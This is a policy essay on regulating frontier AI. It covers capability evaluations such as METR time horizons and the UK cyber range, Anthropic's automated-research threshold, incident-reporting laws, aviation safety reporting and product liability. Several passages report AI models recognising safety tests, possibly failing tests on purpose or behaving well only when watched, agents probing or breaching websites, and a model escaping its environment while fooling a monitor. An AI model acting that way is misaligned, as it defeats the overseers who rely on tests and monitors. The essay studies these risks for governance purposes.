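Both governments could obey a FLOP limit and still build a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues say their methods can show whether a developer followed a technical rule, but not whether the rule reduces the risk. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time a treaty takes effect.

The treaty could lower its training limit every few years, but the limit would soon cover ordinary computers. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is the hardest part to verify. A few people with a modest number of chips may be able to develop a new algorithm. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistle-blowers to find out about such work, and then judge whether it leads toward superintelligence or only makes an existing product cheaper. The Biological Weapons Convention has the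 same difficulty with laboratories that could be making either vaccines or weapons.

Plan A depends less on a fixed number of FLOP because it caps what models can do. The two governments would limit something closer to the danger itself, but they would also need capability tests that both trusted.

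## Capability evaluations as triggers for obligations

AI developers and the EU already use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, though no two governments have yet agreed on tests that both would trust.

### From a test score to a duty

A developer names an ability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, picks tests that should reveal it, and commits in advance to precautions if a model passes the tests. Anthropic published an early policy of this kind in 2023. In May 2025 it applied stricter security and tighter limits on weapons questions to its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but acted because it could no longer rule this out.

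The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and reports that it refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The model still did not refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI chose the tests.

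The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the same method. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers of models above the EU's compute threshold a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on capabilities, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. At least one tier must be above what the model can do now, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach it. If tests show the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards or keep the model off the market.

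The developer writes the tiers and picks most of the tests, so two companies with equally capable models could have different duties. American power plants, by contrast, must all test their sulphur monitors against the same reference method.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of general capability comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

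METR first pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. It then has a model try every task, records each success or failure, and fits a curve to the results:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is therefore only one hour, and this figure matters more to a company that wants to leave the model unattended. The model may need only minutes to do a four-hour task.

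METR finds the error range by repeatedly resampling its tasks and results at random and refitting the curve. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent range of 170 to 729. The range is wide because few of the tasks are long. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest.

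The problem was worse for the next model, Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the range was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. If a law had imposed duties at a horizon of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether they applied to Opus 4.6.

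Measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. If they are all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how capable any one model is, which is what a trigger has to be based on.

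Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

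In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Doubling at that rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would give almost 70 hours by November. The new tasks may explain the gap, but so may error in the February figure, since starting from 5.3 hours would give 30.

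On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so harder tasks have to be very long. To time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of expert work, or about a year and a half for one full-time employee. At the current rate of doubling, the length of task the models can complete would grow more than thirtyfold by the time that employee finished.

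The tasks on which people still do better than models are often ones that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results depend on the markers' opinions, so they are awkward to write into a rule.

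Capability evaluations also raise the question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when software can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the same speed-up may not have occurred in other kinds of work.

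*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time-horizon estimates based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimates were converted from a broader index of test scores, not measured directly by METR. The conversion may account for part of the gap, but an error in it would have to be enormous to explain all of it. Real work is messier than test tasks, so a time horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a company can hand over any three-day job to AI.

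### A cyber test that went from no successes to all

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability more directly, by giving a model a simulated company network and seeing whether it can break in. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. The institute then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weakness planted for models to find.

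AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
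| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. But the difference between 78 and 100 percent hardly matters to a company whose network is under attack.

The test conditions matter more. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That makes sense for measuring capability, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder that spent 15 hours on its network. The institute still considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for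 both models.

The test had a serious weakness as a trigger because it gave no result between "cannot do this" and "does this every time". A government that waited for it would have acted only after models had fully acquired the ability. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected models to take much longer to solve the network. Now that two models have solved it, the test cannot measure how much better the next one is.

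On other tests, models still fail the hardest tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of "Easy" challenges on real software and hardware, 30 percent of "Medium", 39 percent of "Hard" and none of "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had also done slightly better on "Hard" than on "Medium", which suggests that people judge poorly which tasks will be difficult for a model. Duties tied to a level on such a scale could therefore begin earlier or later than its designers intended.

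### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

A developer can avoid acting too late by using a threshold that also covers what it expects to happen. Anthropic's policy does this for one of the risks the company takes most seriously, that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work and governments cannot keep pace. The threshold applies if the company either observes a dramatic acceleration or expects one.

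Anthropic has to judge this itself. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had been allowed to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also said a figure above two was plausible. One of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

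Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main estimates:

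| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
| Anthropic's internal index of test scores | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A threshold of two falls in the middle of these ranges, so they don't settle whether the true value is above or below it. American officials had the same difficulty with Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit, but they could look at the whole set of tests, whereas METR had one company and about a year of faster progress to look at.

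The result also depends on what the factor of two refers to. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress doubled, and a fifth of the increase would have happened anyway, AI raised the speed from 1.2 to 2 times its original level, a factor of only about 1.7. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had earlier estimated a factor above two for individual researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day. That estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

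METR staff also disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that the dramatic acceleration threshold itself seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

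On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

There is a good case for acting on a forecast, since Zero Energy showed how little warning an observed result may give. But outsiders have a much harder time checking a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since any developer could use a description of what speeds up research. But without that evidence, the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion, as well as Anthropic's.

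METR is fairly credible. It took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there. But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

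A regulator with a legal right to see the full evidence could solve much of this problem without making the evidence public. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the unredacted report. That would let somebody other than the company and the outsiders it invited judge whether it had crossed the line, although they would still be judging a forecast.

### Capability and harm in a laboratory trial

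Even a perfect capability test would not measure harm. A model may know a lot about dangerous biology, for example, and still give little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site tested this in a randomised trial, which it ran in mid-2025 and published in 2026.

The trial had 153 participants with little laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models. Both groups attempted practical biology tasks chosen to resemble steps in a process that worries biosecurity experts. Active Site registered its analysis in advance, and the assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

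In the group with language models, 5.2 percent of participants (about four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group without. That difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

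The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no dangerous help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a significant difference even if models had doubled the completion rate. The trial also cannot show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do. Such trials take months to run, and developers have replaced the tested models by the time researchers publish the results.

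Testing a model alone takes days, so companies and regulators will probably keep using such tests to trigger obligations. They can defend this as a precaution, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge cannot pass it on. But a passing score shows only that the model could help someone. The trial measured how much that knowledge helped people, but even this doesn't establish how likely harm is, because most people who could do the work would never want to hurt anyone.

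### Tests without common standards

A capability score depends on how hard the tester tried. A model may fail with one set of tools and succeed with another, or succeed only with more attempts or more compute. When METR replaced the software in which it runs its tests, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly lower on the same tasks. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold could test with modest effort and truthfully report that its model failed.

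Standards could make results comparable by fixing the number of attempts, the budget and the tools, as the sulphur rules fix how a plant must test its monitor. But the best way to use a model changes every few months, so a fixed procedure would soon understate what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. Standards could instead require developers to show that an independent team with a set budget had failed to find the ability. The result would then depend on the team's skill, which somebody would also have to check.

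People have to monitor models in use to find out how well the tests predict real behaviour. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release remained underdeveloped and lacked even shared terms. Testing before release receives far more money and attention. Christoph's risk multiplier for compute permits would have the same weakness.

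### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers they predict evaluators want. Unrealistic data or odd responses from a tool can reveal the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an extreme example. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

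The 96 percent figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96 percent of the tests. Its significance also depends on how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere cannot use that suspicion to tell tests from real work, so its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of this if the model suspects a test only when there is one.

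Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts much less doubt on the model's successes than on its failures or good behaviour. A model that broke into the simulated Zero Energy network was able to do so, whether or not it knew the network was a simulation. But a model that fails a hacking test may have failed on purpose, and one that behaves well may be doing so because it expects to be watched. Tests are therefore more reliable for imposing duties on a developer than for excusing it from them. They are least reliable for measuring whether a model would escape human control, because those measures depend on good behaviour.

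Volkswagen's engineers deliberately produced a similar effect with software that detected tests from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The cars limited their nitrogen oxide emissions during tests but emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars, drove them on ordinary roads and found the excess. The following year, the American authorities accused the company of cheating.

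From September 2017, new car models in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads. The EU had begun work on this test before the scandal. At first, it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxides on the road as the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and traffic and weather vary. Regulators accepted a less precise measurement because it was much harder to cheat.

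The nearest equivalent for AI is to watch models while they do real work, or to build tests from records of real work so that a model cannot easily tell it is being tested. OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses other AI systems to look for misbehaviour. This could reveal everyday problems such as cheating on tasks. But the UK institute warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

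A road test also works well for cars because a car pollutes on every mile. A model might do something seriously harmful only once in 100,000 tasks, and an inspector would then have to examine about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Inspectors cannot let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it would succeed, so the most dangerous abilities will still need simulated tests.

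The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, because anyone can rent a car and drive it. Records of how people use an AI model belong to the developer and its customers, and often contain private information. Independent testing of AI in everyday use would therefore require a law that gives inspectors access to those records, and rules on what they may read.

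## Incident reporting

A less intrusive way to learn how AI behaves in use is to let developers keep the records but require them to report serious incidents. California, New York and the EU have passed laws that do this. Separately, a non-profit and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keep public lists of incidents.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires developers to report every *critical safety incident*. The text of the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

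- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single event.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
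- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the definition's item on deception covers near misses. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt.

New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned some of the act's key definitions with California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* adds that the duty to report covers all frontier developers, including those too small to be subject to some of the law's other duties.

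The EU's AI Act has a broader category, the *serious incident*. It currently covers any incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match could therefore be a serious incident in the EU but would not count in California.

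The AI Act uses this definition in two duties, one for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and one for developers of the largest general-purpose models.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an emergency | January 2026 |
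| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 if someone has died, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | The authority of the country where it happened, or the EU's AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU, models above 10^25 FLOP | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

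A July 2026 amendment, described in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the EU rules that classify an AI system as high-risk. These rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The article on incident reports has applied since August 2026 as planned, but it covers almost no systems until the classification rules take effect.

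The public will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the reports, and the Act's public database lists high-risk systems, not incidents.

A developer also has to decide whether its system caused the harm, since the EU definition covers only events that the system led to. Causation is easy to judge when a robot hits someone, but much harder when a person dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that many other terms in the definition are vague or undefined. A cautious company might therefore report everything while a less cautious one reports almost nothing, and both could claim to have followed the law.

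An event in Australia shows how much the definition of a reportable incident matters. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June 2026, and the prime minister then announced a regulator that would make rapid incident reporting compulsory. If nobody was hurt, California's law would require a report only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition might cover a similar breach in Europe if it exposed patients' data.

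### Two public lists

The AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms" from AI in the real world. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. The founder, Sean McGregor, chose the term "incident" because it covers deliberate harm, which "accident" and "malfunction" do not (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The database had 6,173 reports in May 2026. Many incidents have several reports, and in mid-November the newest incident was number 1828.

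In July 2026 the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The next named contributor had 93.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. AI then summarises each event and labels it an incident if harm has occurred, or a hazard if harm is plausible. On 12 November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from the OECD's count of about 17,629 in mid-September, an increase of more than 20 a day.

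The OECD's list is ten times as long as the AI Incident Database, partly because it covers a much wider range of events. In November 2026 its hazards included a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The list also counts as an incident an AI model's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered.

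### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents on a list depends on three quantities:

*incidents recorded = amount of use × incidents per use × share recorded*

Suppose a list records 200 incidents in one year and 400 in the next. If the list caught 10 percent of incidents in the first year and 15 percent in the second, the true number rose from 2,000 to about 2,670. If people also used AI three times as much in the second year, incidents per use fell by more than half, even though the recorded count doubled.

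Santoro found that AI accident data lack the amount of use, the denominator needed to calculate an accident rate. Robotaxi companies can count miles, but general-purpose models have no obvious unit of use. An agent that works for two days on one request could count as one use or as thousands. The OECD measures incidents as a share of all news about AI, and that share has declined. But it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

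The definition must also stay the same from year to year. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The OECD changed its method in November 2024, as its *Event Registry data* page explains, so earlier and later figures are not strictly comparable. In automated lists, a new version of the AI that labels events may also apply the definition differently. MIT's tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to see how consistent the labels were.

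The share of incidents recorded can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, compared with 108 from November to January. At least 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos had prompted a search through older local coverage, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search improved the database, but comparing its entries by country would make harm look unusually common in Kosovo.

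A count of software vulnerabilities can mislead when flaws become easier to find. Suppose AI helps researchers record 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year, up from 50,000 the year before. Many of the extra flaws may have been in the software for years, so the increase could mostly reflect more effective searching rather than worse software.

Suppose the number of recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 between two years as people search harder for them, and attackers exploit 1 percent of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would also double, from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stayed the same. The extra searching would therefore not explain everything, although exploited flaws are also counted only if somebody notices them. AI incident figures will be as easy to misread when the new laws take full effect. A jump in reports could mean that AI had become more dangerous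 or only that companies had started to obey the law.

### Estimating what the lists miss

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later see how many of a second catch have marks. Researchers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, on two lists of incidents. If one list has *A* incidents, the other has *B*, and *M* appear on both, then

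*estimated total = A × B ÷ M*

Suppose the lists have 200 and 150 incidents, with 50 in common. The longer list contains 50 of the shorter list's 150 incidents, or a third. If the shorter list is a fair sample of everything that happened, the longer one contains about a third of all incidents, so the total is about 200 × 150 ÷ 50 = 600. The two lists together contain 300 different incidents, so about 300 more are on neither. Chance alone could put the total between about 480 and 710.

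The formula assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Lists drawn from the news break this assumption. Suppose there were 1,200 incidents, but journalists reported only 600, and each list is a random sample of those 600. The lists would still share about 50 incidents, and the estimate would still be 600, the number reported. Comparing the lists could not reveal the other 600 incidents because neither list could include them.

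Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If researchers failed to notice that ten pairs of entries described the same event, they would count 40 matches instead of 50 and estimate a total of 750. The overlap can also be too small because the lists specialise, for example if one mainly covers cars and the other mainly covers scams.

A much better second list would come from companies' own records, since a developer may know about incidents that never reached a journalist. The new laws will create such lists, but outsiders will not be able to match the reports with public ones because they will be confidential. Regulators could match them and publish only the estimated total, without revealing any company's secrets.

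Companies' lists will have gaps too, because a company often has good reason not to report an incident. A developer that files no incident report looks the same as one that had no incidents, whereas an American power plant must report a pessimistic figure for any hour its monitor misses. New York's penalty for a large developer's first violation is up to $1 million. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent, the expected penalty for hiding an incident would be at most $200,000, far less than the bad publicity might cost a company with revenue above $500 million.

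### Protected reports in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a hillside, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the aviation authority, which could suspend their licences. The authority also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots who have committed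 another violation in the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports.

There is good evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free of punishment, and the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase, but the threat of punishment had clearly kept most incidents hidden before.

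It is harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. A group of American airlines, manufacturers and officials studied accident and incident data to choose safety measures, and it credits this work with cutting the risk of death on commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. But airlines were also fitting better warning systems and retiring older aircraft, and nobody ran a trial comparing airlines with and without protected reporting. The reports have led to corrections of confusing charts, procedures and runway markings, and it is reasonable to think that some of these corrections saved lives.

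NASA warns that even its aviation incident reports do not show how often a problem occurs, because they are voluntary. Accident rates come from a separate system, in which airlines record their flight hours and the law requires an investigation of every serious crash.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examines reporting systems in other fields and proposes a mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reports for AI. California's SB 53 already does part of this by letting the public report critical safety incidents and protecting some employees who speak up. But it does not promise developers lighter treatment for admitting a near miss. Pilots also have a stronger motive than AI developers to learn from near misses, because an accident would put their own lives at risk.

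Some AI near misses become public even without a protected reporting channel. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website during another company's safety tests. Epoch could not verify which models were involved, so it named none. A protected channel might have brought together Epoch's report and the logs needed to identify the models.

### What incident data can support

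People can learn from an incident without knowing how often similar incidents happen. On 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid a large vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was injured, and the city suspended the service while it looked for the cause. One well-described event was enough to act on, because the same software would probably make the same mistake again.

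To order a recall, a regulator similarly needs evidence of a defect that other copies of the product share, not an estimate of how many people it has harmed. The EU's rules help preserve that evidence. A provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later investigation of the cause. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. General-purpose models are harder to recall than cars because thousands of other products may depend on a model, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can keep using them.

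Besides examples of accidents, insurers need to know how many customers could have had one and how much each one cost. They could build useful tables for common harms such as robotaxi collisions, for which companies record both crashes and miles. The AI Incident Database is a poor basis for this because it mixes very different harms. The 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 included 27 scams, 25 political influence campaigns and 19 failures such as invented legal citations. Even a large number of false citations would not help anyone estimate the chance that a model will help terrorists build a biological weapon.

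The absence of catastrophes is weak evidence that AI is safe, just as it would be weak evidence that a private regulator is effective. Even if the risk of a catastrophe were 26 percent a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of a decade without one. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only very high levels of risk, and mostly for models that developers had already replaced with more capable ones.

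Because crashes are rare, aviation investigators study the smaller failures that precede them. The same approach could help with some AI accidents. Suppose an agent breaks out of its permitted environment once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one breach in 100. An undetected breach would then occur once in a million tasks, and a company could estimate this rate without waiting for a disaster.

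Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. A bird that flies into an engine does not also disable the fire alarm, but a model capable of breaking out may also be unusually good at fooling the monitor. In that case, undetected breaches would be much more common than one in a million. California's law requires developers to report deception before anyone is hurt, which provides the best early warning of any of these definitions. But developers can report only the deception they discover, so an absence of reports could mean either that no model deceived its developer or that one did so without being detected.

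## Liability and insurance for AI harm

A lawsuit starts from one injury, so a court can decide it without knowing how many other incidents went unreported. In a negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the injury, and how large the loss was. In strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective rather than that the defendant was careless.

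AI makes a defect harder to prove, though it changes little about how people prove a death or a hospital bill. American courts often ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. That is hard to show for a chatbot, because nobody writes its answers in advance and developers often cannot explain them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why such systems make the choices they do. Claimants therefore tend to point to missing safeguards, such as a rule that ends conversations about suicide.

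Chatbots have an advantage as evidence because an expert can rerun them. Suppose a model given the same conversation produces the harmful answer in 300 of 1,000 runs without a safeguard and in 5 of 1,000 with it. The missing safeguard very probably led to that answer. But the experiment cannot show what the person would have done after reading a safer answer, which makes causation the hardest part of many cases.

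### When a product raises the risk by 40 percent

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have suffered some injury in a given year anyway. The chatbot raises the risk by 40 percent, so 140 users suffer it. The chatbot is responsible for 40 of the 140 injuries, or 29 percent. In general,

*share due to the product = (R − 1) / R*

where *R* is the users' risk divided by what it would have been without the product. Here *R* is 1.4.

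American and British courts usually require a claimant to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, meaning a probability above 50 percent. A claimant who relies only on statistics therefore needs *R* to be above 2. Each of the 140 users can show only a 29 percent probability, so a court with no other evidence would reject every claim, and the company would pay nothing for the 40 injuries it caused. If *R* were 2.1, the product would have caused 110 of 210 injuries, or 52 percent, and the company would have to pay for all 210.

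The formula holds only if the chatbot never prevents an injury. A chatbot that prevented 20 injuries and caused 60 would also leave 140 people injured, but it would have caused 43 percent of those injuries instead of 29 percent.

Researchers would also struggle to measure *R*. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more than others, so users could have more injuries even if the chatbot were harmless. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but nobody could ethically run one to find out whether a chatbot causes suicide. Estimates of *R* can also be imprecise, even when they come from trials. If a study of injuries gave the same range as Active Site's laboratory trial, 0.74 to 2.62, the share due to the product could be anything from zero to 62 percent.

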